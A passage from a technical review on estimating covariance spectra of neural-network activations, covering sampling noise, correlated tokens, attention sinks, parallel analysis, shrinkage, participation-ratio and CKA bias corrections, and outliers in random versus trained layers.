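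The general law still requires each activation to be a linear mixture of independent variables with equal variance, and the activations to be independent of one another. Under these conditions, the law can also be inverted to estimate the population spectrum from the sample spectrum, and several corrected estimators are based on this inversion.

### The number of signal directions depends on the rule

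Suppose a layer with 4,096 dimensions has population eigenvalues λⱼ = 1/j. Fitting a white-noise bulk requires a value for the noise variance σ², and the median eigenvalue is a popular choice because a few large spikes hardly affect it. Here the median is about 1/2,048. At 16,384 tokens, γ is 0.25, so the upper edge of the bulk is 2.25/2,048, or about 0.0011, and 910 of the population eigenvalues exceed it. With unlimited data, the edge falls to the median and the count rises to 2,048, because half of any list of distinct numbers lies above its median.

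Another researcher might estimate σ² from the mean eigenvalue, as when scaling the total variance. We get a third answer by using the general law to count the sample eigenvalues that lie outside the continuous band. For this spectrum, eigenvalues j and j + 1 stay separate only while j is below about √n/π.

| Rule | 16,384 tokens | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| White-noise edge, σ² from the median | 910 | 2,048 |
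| White-noise edge, σ² from the mean | 204 | 460 |
| General law, eigenvalues clear of the band | about 40 | 4,096 |

The white-noise rows use the population eigenvalues directly, so sampling error in the eigenvalues does not explain the disagreement. The participation ratio of the same spectrum is 48, and covering 90% of the variance takes about 1,680 directions. These numbers are all arithmetically correct, but the population has no boundary between signal and noise. The 40th direction has only 2.5% more variance than the 41st, and the 910th has only 0.1% more than the 911th.

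In a power-law spectrum, sampling error mixes real directions with their neighbours, whereas in the spiked model it tilts a real direction towards noise. The squared tilt of eigenvector j towards the next eigenvector is about j²/n while that number is small, by the same argument that gives the tilt of a spike. With n = 16,384 tokens, this is below 1% at rank 10, but near rank 100 it is too large for the approximation to hold, and neighbouring eigenvectors have blended. Researchers should not interpret the 100th eigenvector by itself, even though the variance around that rank is real.

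### Neighbouring tokens are not independent samples

Unequal variances change the shape of the bulk. Correlations between samples make it wider, because 1,000 tokens from one article carry less information than 1,000 tokens from 1,000 articles. Studies of brain scans face the same problem, since each scan resembles the one before. *Addressing the Between-Group Comparison Problem* (2021) gives an effective sample size for that case:

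n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ψ²)

where ψ² is the mean squared correlation between pairs of samples. If the correlation between two tokens is ρ raised to the power of their distance, the divisor works out to (1 + ρ²)/(1 − ρ²). For ρ = 0.9 that is 9.5, so covariance estimates from 16,384 tokens are about as accurate as estimates from 1,720 independent ones. *Cleaning large-dimensional covariance matrices for correlated samples* (2021) uses a simpler rule, n(1 − e^(−1/τ)) for correlations that last about τ steps, and also arrives at a tenth.

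Using an effective token count in the textbook formula still underestimates the upper edge of the noise spectrum. *Eigenvalue density of empirical covariance matrix for correlated samples* describes how to compute the full spectrum, and Yao (2011), in *A note on a Marčenko-Pastur type theorem for time series*, derives an equation for the same purpose. For white noise with σ² = 1, γ = 0.25 and ρ = 0.9, the upper edge is about 8.2. The textbook formula gives 2.25 with the actual token count and 6.5 with the effective count of 1,720. Pure noise would therefore produce many apparent outliers above the textbook edge of 2.25, some more than three times that value.

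In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured the average dot product between the standardised activations of tokens at different distances from each other, in five language models with 160 million to 9 billion parameters. The correlation faded with distance, but more slowly in deeper layers. In real text it levelled off at a plateau because all the tokens in a text share a component, the average activation for that text. This plateau was higher in deeper layers.

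Weak correlations can have a large effect if they persist across a text. If every pair of activations in a 1,024-token text has a correlation of just 0.1, each token has 1,023 partners with a squared correlation of 0.01, and the divisor is 1 + 10.23, or about 11. This is larger than the divisor for a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours that fades quickly with distance.

The effective sample size also differs between directions, so no single γ describes them all. Cagnetta and Acevedo used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of them active at once. Removing one persistent feature over the tokens where it was active reduced the autocorrelation there by 3% to 13%, depending on the model and the texts, while removing a feature that was active only briefly reduced it by less than 1%. A direction that tracks the subject of a text may therefore get only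 one new sample per text. If 16,384 tokens come from 16 texts, that direction has 16 samples, while one that responds to punctuation has thousands.

Subtracting each text's mean removes the plateau, but it also removes the differences between texts, which may be what the researcher wants to study. Li and colleagues avoid most of the problem by recording only the last token of each text, but this requires processing a whole text for every sample.

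The tokens are not identically distributed either. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that the intrinsic dimension of activations (roughly, the number of independent ways they vary) grows along a text, and that the correlations between tokens change with position. They also found that up to 80% of an activation's variance lies within the span of the previous 500 activations, whereas 500 random directions in 4,096 dimensions would capture only 12%. A covariance matrix pooled over all positions therefore mixes different populations, and its eigenvectors can reflect the difference between early and late tokens.

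### Means, massive activations and attention sinks

If a researcher forgets to subtract the mean μ, the population matrix becomes C + μμᵀ. The extra term is a spike of strength |μ|², and in high dimensions a small mean in each coordinate is enough to produce one. Suppose each of 4,096 coordinates has standard deviation 1 and mean 0.1. The shift would be hard to notice in a plot of any one coordinate, but |μ|² is about 41. At γ = 0.25, the sample spectrum has an outlier at about 42, well above the noise edge at 2.25.

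Subtracting the mean solves that problem but not a related one, in which a few activations are enormously longer than the rest. In many language models the first token of a text develops an activation with a norm thousands of times its previous value. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove what this does to the spectrum of a single text. Let M be the squared length of the first activation, R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and α the fraction of R that lies along the first activation. (This α is unrelated to the power-law exponent.) Then the largest squared singular value of the uncentred table of activations satisfies

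σ₁² ≥ M + αR.

The bound holds because the largest squared singular value is the maximum sum of squared projections onto any single direction, and projecting onto the direction of the first activation already gives M + αR. For a text of 1,024 tokens whose first activation is 100 times as long as each of the others, M is 10,000 and R is 1,023, so one direction holds at least about 91% of the total even if α is zero. If the first activation is 1,000 times as long, the share is at least about 99.9%.

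Centring removes only about 0.1% of what the long activations add to the spectrum, because they occur on one token in 1,024 and so shift the pooled mean by 1/1,024 of their length. A researcher has to leave those tokens out or analyse them separately. Identifying them by their norms is safer than dropping the first token, since massive activations also appear on delimiters. This effect may explain why two directions held 90% of the variance in GPT-2.

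Such an outlier is real and would survive any amount of new data, but it reflects little about the text. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the first token's activation grows abruptly at one layer and becomes nearly the same for every input. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues showed that this activation's large norm causes the spectrum to concentrate. When they removed one component's contribution to the first token in the first layer of Llama 3 8B, the entropy of the spectrum stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02.

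The same intervention eliminated the model's attention sinks. Attention gives each token a weighted average of information from itself and earlier tokens, and a sink is a token, usually the first, that gets a large share of the weight whatever its meaning. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) treats sinks as spikes, using the covariance between tokens instead of between coordinates, so an eigenvector is a pattern over positions in the text. If many tokens give much of their weight to the first one, their attention outputs share a component, which adds a single strong direction to the covariance matrix.

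Kim and colleagues tested this on a Qwen model with about a billion parameters and a learned gate that scales down attention outputs. On 16 passages of 512 tokens, the gate reduced the share of variance above the Marchenko–Pastur edge and moved the largest eigenvalue closer to that edge. Directions closely aligned with the sinks kept 74% of their standardised variance, while weakly aligned ones kept 94.5%. The paper rightly calls the white-noise edge a reference, because text would produce eigenvalues above it even without sinks. The comparison before and after the gate is therefore better evidence than the position of any one eigenvalue.

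### Smooth curves from random walks

Sometimes the samples form a path, such as one token's activations after each layer or one input's activations at many points in training. The path often looks like a smooth arc when plotted along its top two principal components, which can be mistaken for a sign that the process has distinct stages.

A random walk gives the same arc. Start at the origin of a space with thousands of dimensions and take T steps, each in a random direction. Independent steps in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the inner product between two positions depends almost entirely on how many steps they have in common. After centring, the T × T matrix of inner products has eigenvectors very close to the cosine waves

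cos(πk(t − ½)/T), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

with eigenvalues nearly proportional to 1/k² for small k. The first component therefore holds 6/π² of the variance, about 61%, the second 15% and the third 7%. The participation ratio is 2.5 however many dimensions the walk has.

The first cosine moves steadily from one extreme to the other, while the second goes from one extreme to the other and back. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. The walk therefore appears to stay in a plane and turn around halfway, although every step was equally likely to go in any direction. The spectrum is also a power law with an exponent of 2, caused only by dependence between the samples.

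Shuffling the order of the points cannot show whether the arc is an artifact, because a covariance matrix does not depend on the order of its samples. Shuffling each coordinate separately destroys the path, so the real data will differ clearly from that null model. A fairer comparison keeps the steps between points, flips the sign of each at random, and adds them up again. If the new paths give similar arcs and eigenvalues, the original arc is not evidence of stages. A process with real stages can also produce an arc, so a researcher would need other evidence to tell whether the stages exist.

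### Signals spread over many directions

All the outlier tests assume that the signal occupies a few directions. Li and colleagues found evidence against this in language models. When they kept only the top 50 directions of the last layer in Pythia-6.9B, its accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 90% to 33%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. When they removed only those 50 directions, accuracy was 91%. Results for five other models were similar. The information needed for this task was evidently available outside the directions that an outlier test would pick first.

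When the number of signal directions grows in proportion to d, theory no longer predicts a few eigenvalues separating from an intact bulk. *Functional Renormalization for Signal Detection* (Finotello, Lahoche and Samary, 2025) describes recent work on this case. As the signal gets stronger, the bulk first changes shape, then develops a second hump, and only later splits in two. The data contain recoverable information about the signal even while the spectrum has a single hump and no outliers.

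Bradde and Bialek (2016), in *PCA meets RG*, argue that any cutoff in a nearly continuous spectrum is arbitrary, and that it is more useful to study what happens as the cutoff moves. They use the renormalisation group, a method from physics that gradually removes a system's fine details and tracks which features of its description grow or fade. Here, the fine details are the low-variance components. If the remaining data look more and more Gaussian as components are removed, the discarded detail had little effect on the large-scale description. If the data settle into a stable non-Gaussian form, they have collective structure that no single eigenvector represents. Bradde and Bialek found signs of such a form in recordings from a retina responding to films of natural scenes. In financial data, they separated components dominated by sampling noise from a smaller but still substantial number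 that were non-Gaussian.

Finotello and colleagues use this idea to detect signals. In their model, the square-root shape of the Marchenko–Pastur density near its upper edge determines how quickly each kind of interaction grows or fades. A signal inside the bulk changes that shape and therefore the rates. They added Gaussian noise to a photograph of a plush cat, in a 20,000 by 18,000 matrix, and varied the strength of the picture. The rates began to change at a strength of about 0.15, well below the threshold of 0.97 given by the formula for a single spike.

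That comparison makes the method look better than it is. The threshold of 0.97 applies to one direction of standard size, while a photograph has many directions, some of them strong. Finotello and colleagues removed a few tens of ordinary outliers from the spectrum before running their analysis, so plain PCA would have detected the picture at some of the strengths they tried. Their result concerns the part of the picture that remained in the bulk. On handwritten digits, where a few outliers carry almost all the information, the method found only faint traces in the bulk, as they expected.

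Neither group tested its method on the activations of an artificial network. The detector measures distance from a baseline, which Finotello and colleagues compare to the blank sample a chemist runs before the real one. They could make a blank by leaving out the photograph and keeping the Gaussian noise. A deterministic network has no noise to record separately, so a researcher would first have to choose a blank, which could be random numbers, shuffled activations, or the same inputs passed through an untrained network.

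## Methods that correct a spectrum for finite sampling

Shuffled data have the longest history of the possible baselines. In 1965, Horn proposed parallel analysis, which compares a spectrum with the spectra of structureless data. In the version now popular, researchers make the structureless data by shuffling their own data.

### Parallel analysis

*Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) sets out the procedure for a centred table with one row per activation and one column per coordinate:

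1. Shuffle each column separately, so that every coordinate keeps its values but loses its relation to the others.
2. Compute the singular values of the shuffled table, which are the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues up to a constant.
3. Repeat, 19 times by default.
4. Keep the largest real singular value if it exceeds the largest value from all 19 shuffled tables. Then compare second-largest with second-largest, and so on, stopping at the first failure.

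If the coordinates and the tokens are independent, the real table is one of 20 equivalent tables, so a direction passes by chance one time in 20. The researcher does not have to estimate σ² or assume Gaussian data.

*Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2017) gave the first theoretical justification for parallel analysis. Shuffling leaves independent noise statistically unchanged but destroys structure that the columns share. As a result, in certain high-dimensional models, parallel analysis reliably selects the large components but misses smaller ones.

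Part of the reason is an effect called shadowing. Suppose each of 4,096 coordinates has noise variance 1, and one strong direction adds a variance of 4,096, spread evenly over the coordinates. Shuffling turns that added variance into extra noise, which doubles the variance of every column and, at γ = 0.25, moves the shuffled edge from 2.25 to 4.5. A second direction with a true variance of 4 has a sample eigenvalue of about 4.33, which is far above the real noise but below the shuffled edge, so it fails the test. In GPT-2, where two directions hold 90% of the variance after the third block, shuffling could raise the noise level tenfold. The usual remedy is to remove the strongest component and start again, but *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) reports that even the improved versions remain sensitive to large signals.

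The opposite problem arises when a strong direction lies along a single coordinate. Shuffling that column leaves its variance unchanged, so every shuffled table has the same large eigenvalue as the real one. Parallel analysis therefore misses this direction, because it detects only covariance between coordinates.

Shuffling single tokens also removes the correlation between neighbouring tokens, which makes the null model too narrow. If the texts have equal length, a researcher can instead shuffle whole texts, in a different order for each coordinate, so that each coordinate keeps its correlations within a text. Subtracting the average activation at each position before the shuffle prevents position effects from surviving it.

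None of these methods creates a boundary between signal and noise if the population spectrum has none. For the layer with eigenvalues 1/j, if variance is spread evenly over the coordinates, parallel analysis would select roughly 250 directions at 16,384 tokens. With unlimited data, it would select 460 because the shuffled eigenvalues would all equal the mean. This is the same number as the white-noise edge based on the mean would select.

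### Shrinkage

Since sampling stretches the spectrum, an obvious repair is to pull the eigenvalues towards the middle. Linear shrinkage, which Ledoit and Wolf proposed in 2004, replaces each eigenvalue λ with

(1 − a)λ + a·m,

where m is the mean eigenvalue. The eigenvectors stay the same. For large independent samples, the best value of a is about γm²/(V + γm²), where V is the variance of the population eigenvalues around m. For white noise V is zero, so a is 1 and every eigenvalue becomes m, which is correct. For the eigenvalues 1/j in 4,096 dimensions, with 16,384 tokens, a is only 0.3%. The few largest eigenvalues make V so big that they switch off the correction for the thousands of small ones.

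Nonlinear shrinkage gives each eigenvalue its own correction. *Cross-validation based Nonlinear Shrinkage* (2016) traces the idea to an algorithm Stein proposed in 1975; later methods invert the general Marchenko–Pastur law. The right correction depends on its purpose. The direction with ℓ = 2 at γ = 0.25 has a sample eigenvalue of 2.5. Correcting it to 2 is right for studying the shape of the spectrum, but a covariance matrix built from the sample eigenvectors has a smaller squared error with 1.6, the true variance along the misaligned eigenvector. Inverting the law requires independent samples, so it shrinks the eigenvalues too little when tokens are correlated.

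### Cross-validated spectra

A more direct way to get the 1.6 is to compute the eigenvectors vᵢ on one part of the data and measure the variance along them on the rest:

held-out variance = vᵢᵀ S_test vᵢ

The held-out activations were not used to choose vᵢ, so their variance along vᵢ equals, on average, the population variance in that direction, whatever the shape of the spectrum. White noise gives a flat line at σ² instead of a slope. *Cross-validation based Nonlinear Shrinkage* uses held-out variances as corrected eigenvalues, which gave better results than the competing shrinkage and factor methods on two real datasets.

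Holding out data leaves fewer samples for finding the directions. Splitting 16,384 tokens in half raises γ from 0.25 to 0.5, and the held-out variance for ℓ = 2 drops from 1.6 to 1.33 because the eigenvector is less accurate. Using nine tenths of the data to find the directions, and rotating which tenth is held out, gives about 1.57. The held-out values should stay in their original order. With 8,192 held-out tokens, each value has a standard error of about 1.6%, so the largest of 4,096 pure noise values would be around 1.06, and sorting them would recreate a small version of the original slope.

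Neuroscientists often split repeated trials instead of inputs. They show an animal the same picture twice and keep only what the two responses have in common, which removes the noise of single trials. A deterministic network gives the same activation both times, so splitting repeated trials would return the ordinary spectrum. For a network, the two parts must contain different inputs from different documents, since otherwise the held-out tokens partly repeat the tokens used to choose the directions.

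### Why the participation ratio comes out too low

A layer with equal variance in 4,096 directions, measured with 4,096 independent activations, appears to have a participation ratio of about 2,048. The formula for white data, d/(1 + γ), gives this value, but the cause of this underestimate also affects data that isn't white.

The denominator of the participation ratio is Σλ², which for the population equals the average of (x·y)² over pairs of independent, centred activations x and y. The usual calculation averages over all n² pairs in the sample, including the n pairs in which an activation meets itself. For those pairs the inner product is the activation's squared length, and its square is about (Σλ)² instead of Σλ². The denominator therefore comes out near Σλ² + (Σλ)²/n. Dividing by the numerator, (Σλ)², gives

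1/PR_naive ≈ 1/PR + 1/n.

Chun and colleagues derive this relation with an additional term, 1/N, for experiments that record only N neurons from a large population. The accuracy of the measured value depends on how large n is relative to the true participation ratio, not d. A layer of any width with a true participation ratio of 50 gives a measured value of 49.8 from 10,000 independent tokens. The measured value cannot exceed n for any layer.

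The approximation assumes that activations have similar lengths. If they don't, the effective sample size is n multiplied by (E|x|²)²/E|x|⁴. For example, if a tenth of the tokens have ten times the squared length of the others, this factor is 0.33, and 16,384 tokens reduce the bias only as much as about 5,400 tokens of similar length would.

Chun and colleagues correct the bias by leaving out the self-pairs. Because the mean also has to come from the sample, the full expressions have three terms each:

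A = ⟨|xᵢ|²|xⱼ|²⟩ − 2⟨|xᵢ|²(xⱼ·xₖ)⟩ + ⟨(xᵢ·xⱼ)(xₖ·xₗ)⟩

B = ⟨(xᵢ·xⱼ)²⟩ − 2⟨(xᵢ·xⱼ)(xⱼ·xₖ)⟩ + ⟨(xᵢ·xⱼ)(xₖ·xₗ)⟩

The angle brackets stand for averages in which different letters always refer to different activations, and the corrected participation ratio is A/B. If the neurons are also a sample, the correction also drops products that use the same neuron twice. Although A and B are each unbiased, their ratio is still slightly biased, but usually much less than the uncorrected estimate. Taking ordinary sums and subtracting the terms with repeated indices gives the restricted averages, so the method scales no worse than the naive calculation.

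In a simulation with a true value of 50 and noise of variance 0.2, the corrected estimate stayed near 50 as the number of neurons or stimuli varied widely, with the other fixed at between 100 and 200. The naive formula predicts about 29 for 200 stimuli and 100 neurons, even without noise. When Chun and colleagues discarded data from four sets of brain recordings, from mice, macaques and humans, the corrected estimate changed least. The true values for these recordings are unknown, so this result is stronger evidence of stability than of accuracy.

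They also tested a language model, Llama 3, on 483 sentences in each of nine languages, recording the 4,096 coordinates of each sentence's last token. Correcting for the sampling of neurons made no difference, as expected when every neuron is available, and correcting for the sampling of sentences alone worked as well as correcting for both. With a tenth of the sentences, about 48, the naive values were far too low. Dimensionality still rose towards the middle layers and fell again in the naive values, but the corrected values showed finer differences between layers.

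Sampling one token per sentence makes the samples close to independent. When each text supplies many tokens, two tokens from the same text also resemble each other, so leaving out self-pairs is not enough. In texts of 1,024 tokens with a correlation of 0.1 between every two tokens, same-text pairs add about ten times as much to 1/PR_naive as self-pairs do. The natural extension is to require that samples i, j, k and l come from different texts.

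Even a perfectly corrected participation ratio does not determine the spectrum, because different spectra can have the same ratio. In *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity*, Wang, Mai and colleagues give the example of {7, 7, 1} and {9, 3, 3}, which both have a participation ratio of 25/11.

### What language-model papers report

*Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* computes the participation ratio of feed-forward layers from "a minibatch of N tokens". It gives the layer widths, from 512 to 6,144, but no value for N and no correction for finite samples. It divides by N − 1, which makes the covariance matrix unbiased, but the participation ratio is still biased because it is a nonlinear function of that matrix.

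The omission probably matters little for some of the paper's results. Its typical participation ratios lie between 10 and 80, and with 2,048 independent tokens a reported 80 would mean a true value of 83. But if token correlations reduced the batch to 200 effective samples, the true value would be 133. The paper's main finding is that the participation ratio grows much more slowly with layer width than an entropy-based rank, which reaches 1,777. Finite sampling also lowers that rank, to about d·exp(−γ/2) for white data with γ ≤ 1. At a fixed N, this bias is worse for wider layers, so in white data it would understate the rank's growth. The contrast may well be real, but the fitted exponents are hard to trust without knowing N.

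Other papers vary in what they report. Salfati states the token count and the width. The paper on compressing stored vectors does too, and it compares its results across calibration sizes. Chun and colleagues report n, d and a correction, and show how the estimate changes with n.

### Sampling inputs and sampling neurons

Researchers often use centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare two layers, or a layer and a brain region. For each system, they compute a table of inner products between the centred activations for every pair of inputs. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables. It is 1 if the systems arrange the inputs in the same way, up to rotation and scale, and 0 if their activations are uncorrelated across inputs.

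With too few inputs, two systems look more similar than they are. For two unrelated layers of white noise, each with N neurons, the naive CKA on n inputs is about 1/(1 + n/N). The self-pairs again cause the error, because every input resembles itself in both tables. The table below applies this formula and the earlier ones to noise in 4,096 dimensions.

| Independent inputs | Participation ratio | Entropy-based rank | CKA of two unrelated layers |
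|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 819 | 904 | 0.80 |
| 4,096 | 2,048 | 2,484 | 0.50 |
| 16,384 | 3,277 | 3,615 | 0.20 |
| 409,600 | 4,055 | 4,076 | 0.01 |
| True value | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0 |

A widely used version of CKA removes this bias by leaving out the self-pairs. It is the correction to use when comparing two artificial networks with every neuron recorded.

Having too few neurons makes two systems look too different, and the same correction does not help. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that it then underestimates the true CKA by a factor of about

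1/√[(1 + (PR₁ − 1)/N₁)(1 + (PR₂ − 1)/N₂)].

For 200 neurons from each of two identical populations with a participation ratio of 300, the uncorrected CKA is 0.40 instead of 1. The correction, like the one for the participation ratio, drops products that use the same neuron twice. In a test on two separate sets of electrodes in the same region of a monkey's brain, where the true CKA should be 1, the older estimates were far too low and depended on the number of electrodes, while the new one stayed close to 1 even with very few. The difference can reverse a conclusion. The older estimate suggested that V1, an early visual area, already separates categories of objects, but the corrected similarity between categories there was near 1.

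Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, explain the underestimate through eigenvectors. CKA is a weighted sum of the squared cosines between the two systems' eigenvectors, here patterns over inputs. When few neurons are available, each sample eigenvector spreads over many population eigenvectors, as it does below the BBP threshold, and its overlap with the other system shrinks. If the second system is a fully recorded model, the observed overlaps M and the true overlaps M̃ satisfy, on average,

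M = Q·M̃,

where Q holds the squared cosines between sample and population eigenvectors of the first system.

The denoising method first fits a power law to the sample eigenvalues to estimate the population eigenvalues. It then uses random matrix theory to compute Q, which depends only on the population eigenvalues and the two sample sizes. Q is usually not invertible, so the method finally searches for the M̃, with entries between 0 and 1, that best reproduces M. Only the first few eigenvectors can be recovered, but they account for most of CKA.

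Kang and colleagues tested the method by giving both systems the same population, so that the true similarity was 1. About 20 neurons were enough to infer a value close to 1, although the raw similarity was much lower. This test doesn't measure how accurate the method is at moderate similarities. On recordings from the visual area V2, using 20 of 103 neurons, the inferred values were always higher than the raw ones, but the true similarity is unknown. The method also relies on the power law, which is hard to verify from a short spectrum.

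The bias can also change which model appears most similar to a brain. In a simulation with 200 inputs and 30 neurons, one model matched the brain's first three eigenvectors and another matched the next three more closely. The second model was truly more similar over the top ten eigenvectors, but the first scored higher because finite sampling distorts weak eigenvectors more.

Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no estimator of CKA can be unbiased. They study the distance between the two tables instead of the cosine, because the squared distance has an unbiased estimator. The variance of that estimator is at most a constant times D²ε + ε², where D is the true distance and ε is 1/n + 1/N₁ + 1/N₂ for n inputs and N₁ and N₂ neurons. This rate does not depend on the dimension of the inputs, so complex images need not require far more samples than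 simple ones. But adding inputs stops helping once the neuron terms dominate ε. In tests on monkeys and image classifiers, using roughly equal numbers of inputs and neurons ranked the systems about as well as, or better than, using ten times as many of one alone.

Some properties of a covariance spectrum can stay nearly the same when only some of the neurons are sampled. Wang and colleagues recorded about 2,000 small groups of cells across the brains of larval zebrafish and then analysed random subsets. The participation ratio rose with the size of the subset and levelled off, but the spectrum, plotted against rank divided by the number of cells, hardly changed. Pure noise did not behave this way, so the stability reflects how activity in the fish brain is organised and may not hold in other systems.

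### A procedure for activations

For a network with every neuron available, the inputs are the only thing left to sample. The following steps combine the methods above.

1. **Sample documents.** Name the source, prefer many documents with a few tokens each, and set aside tokens with massive activations. Record the number of documents as well as n and d.
2. **Split by document.** Divide the documents into two halves before computing anything, including the mean.
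3. **Plot the spectrum against n.** Repeat the calculation on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the documents, with the same number of tokens from each. Eigenvalues that are still moving need more data. For the participation ratio, plot 1/PR_naive against one over the number of documents. The points should approach a straight line, and its intercept estimates the inverse of the true value. Naive values of 400 from 1,000 documents and 571 from 2,000, for example, both point to a true value of 1,000.
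4. **Run a permutation null.** Shuffle whole documents separately for each coordinate, and repeat after removing the strongest components.
5. **Measure held-out variance.** Take directions from one half, measure variance on the other, then swap. Where neighbouring eigenvalues are close, compare groups of directions: if the top ten from one half capture nearly as much variance in the other half as that half's own top ten, the group is stable even if its members are not.
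6. **Report intervals.** Keep the directions fixed, resample the held-out documents with replacement, and recompute the variances.

Xiong and colleagues recommend resampling inputs and neurons together, but if every neuron in the network is recorded, only the inputs need resampling. For the corrected participation ratio, copies of a document must count as one document when the calculation leaves out same-text pairs. Otherwise pairs of copies stay in the calculation and the bias returns. Xiong and colleagues warn that this kind of resampling is unreliable when the distance between two systems is near zero, and suggest a permutation test.

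A direction that passes these checks should still appear when more samples are taken from the same source, but this answers only the first of the three questions about an eigenvalue.

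## Separating what training added from what the inputs already contained

Picture a layer that has learned nothing. Its weight matrix W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns of independent random numbers with variance 1/4,096, and its activation for an input x is Wx. The inputs are white noise except along one direction u, perhaps the brightness of a photograph, where the variance is 25 instead of 1. With unlimited inputs, the covariance of the activations is

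C = W(I + 24uuᵀ)Wᵀ = WWᵀ + 24(Wu)(Wu)ᵀ.

This is a population covariance, so it contains no sampling noise. Its spectrum still has a Marchenko–Pastur bulk from 0 to 4, caused by WWᵀ, and an outlier at about 26, caused by brightness. The outlier would keep its variance in held-out photographs and reappear in every new batch, even though training did not create it.

The bulk arises because W is a finite random sample in which each row is one draw, so the number of neurons replaces the number of tokens in the formulas for sampling noise. A wider layer would narrow this bulk, but more photographs would not.

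### How an input spike passes through random layers

Real layers also apply a nonlinear function. Wang and colleagues worked out how this affects the activations in 2024, when they extended the BBP transition to neural network features. They use the n × n table of inner products between activations. Up to a constant factor, it has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the uncentred covariance matrix, but its eigenvectors are patterns over inputs, with one entry per photograph. A pattern such as brightness can therefore be followed from layer to layer, even though each layer has its own coordinates.

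Suppose every input has length close to 1, so that the average eigenvalue of the table is 1. Scale the activation function σ so that its output has mean 0 and variance 1 when its input ξ is a standard Gaussian, and let b = E[σ′(ξ)] be its average slope. The nonlinearity changes an eigenvalue λ to

s = b²λ + (1 − b²).

The linear part of the activation function σ passes on a spike in the input covariance, and the rest of σ acts like added white noise. For tanh, the linear part's share of the output variance, b², is about 0.93, so a spike keeps about 93% of its excess over the average eigenvalue after one very wide layer and about 48% after ten. If b is zero, a spike of ordinary size is not passed on.

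The eigenvalue moves again because the number of neurons is finite, from s to the value z given by the general Marchenko–Pastur equation, where γ is now the number of inputs divided by the number of neurons. As with sampling noise, the spike stays separate from the bulk only if z increases with s at that value of s.

For linear layers of equal width the condition becomes simple. In the units that Wang and colleagues use, a signal of amplitude θ survives L random layers if

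θ⁴ − Lγθ² − (L + 1)γ > 0.

One of their simulations has 5,000 inputs, 15,000 dimensions in every layer and three signals, with amplitudes 2.0, 1.18 and 1.0. With γ at 1/3, the thresholds are 0.76 in the inputs, 1.00 after one layer and 1.18 after two, and the arctan activation raises the last two thresholds slightly. All three signals are therefore outliers in the inputs, but only two remain after the first layer and only the strongest remains after the second. Wider networks lose signals more slowly. When they compared networks with 2,048 to 10,240 neurons per layer, the leading eigenvector stayed aligned with the class labels to a greater depth in the wider ones.

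Random layers can also produce outliers without training or a spike in the inputs. The theory above assumes that E[σ″(ξ)] is zero, which holds for tanh but not for ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Inputs differ slightly in length, and a change in squared length shifts the average output of the random neurons by about ½E[σ″(ξ)] times that change. Because all the neurons shift together, differences in input length create a shared direction of variation whose eigenvalue can lie outside the bulk.

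### Power laws survive random layers too

A straight line on a log-log plot is no better as a sign of learning. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu prove their result for the activations of a random layer whose activation function is a polynomial of degree p. If the input eigenvalues fall off as j^(−α), the eigenvalues of the layer are of order

(log^(p−1)(j + 1) / j)^α

for almost all ranks j, and they stay within logarithmic factors of j^(−α) for the rest.

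The logarithm comes from counting pairs of input directions. When p = 2, the layer multiplies pairs of directions, and the product of directions i and k has a variance proportional to (ik)^(−α). About X log X pairs have a product ik of at most X, so the j-th largest variance belongs to a pair with ik near j/log j and scales as (log j / j)^α. Higher degrees multiply more directions together, which adds more logarithms.

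The exponent is the same in the limit, but a fitted slope can differ noticeably. For α = 1.31 and p = 2, the formula gives a local slope of about −1.12 at rank 1,000. Products also extend the power law past the number of input dimensions. A hundred input directions form 5,050 pairs, so a random layer can have a power law over thousands of directions.

Paquette, Xiao and Zhu also measured the spectra of three image classifiers on CIFAR-10, before and after training. Every layer's spectrum was close to a power law between ranks 11 and 200. The spectrum of the images themselves had a slope of −1.35. An untrained ResNet-20, a small network with shortcut connections around its layers, kept the slope between −1.13 and −1.34, while untrained fully connected networks flattened it layer by layer. After training, the slope in the last layer was −1.40 for the ResNet, −1.46 for a plain convolutional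 network and −1.53 for a fully connected one.

Training steepened these spectra, but their final slopes differ from the images' slope by at most 0.18, and a single random layer can shift a slope by up to 0.26. In the language models discussed earlier, the exponent fell during training. A researcher therefore can't infer learning from a power law or its exponent without knowing the spectrum of the same architecture before training. The theorem can't replace that measurement in language models, because it assumes Gaussian inputs and α above 1, and many trained language-model layers have exponents below 1.

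### Outliers that training creates

Training can of course create outliers. Wang and colleagues analyse the first few gradient steps of a two-layer network, in which the updates nearly all point the same way. After those steps the first layer's weights are approximately

W ≈ W₀ + (ηb/n) Xᵀy aᵀ,

where X holds the n training inputs, y their labels, a the weights of the output layer, and η the sum of the learning rates. The added term has rank one. If η is large enough, it produces an outlier in the weights and then another in the activations on fresh test inputs, where the leading eigenvector aligns with the test labels. At η = 0 there is no such outlier, so this one is learned.

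The size of a learned outlier is a poor guide to its quality. For labels with variance 1 and no noise, the strength of the spike in the weights is

bη√(d/n + b*²),

where d is the number of input dimensions and b* is the average slope of the function that generates the labels. The term d/n comes from accidental correlations in the training set. If the labels are a linear function of the inputs, b* is 1, and the squared cosine between the learned direction and the true one is 1/(1 + d/n). With ten training examples per dimension, this is 0.91. With one example for every four dimensions it drops to 0.2, yet the spike is more than twice as strong. Shuffling the labels would remove b* from the formula but leave d/n, so even training on meaningless labels can create an outlier.

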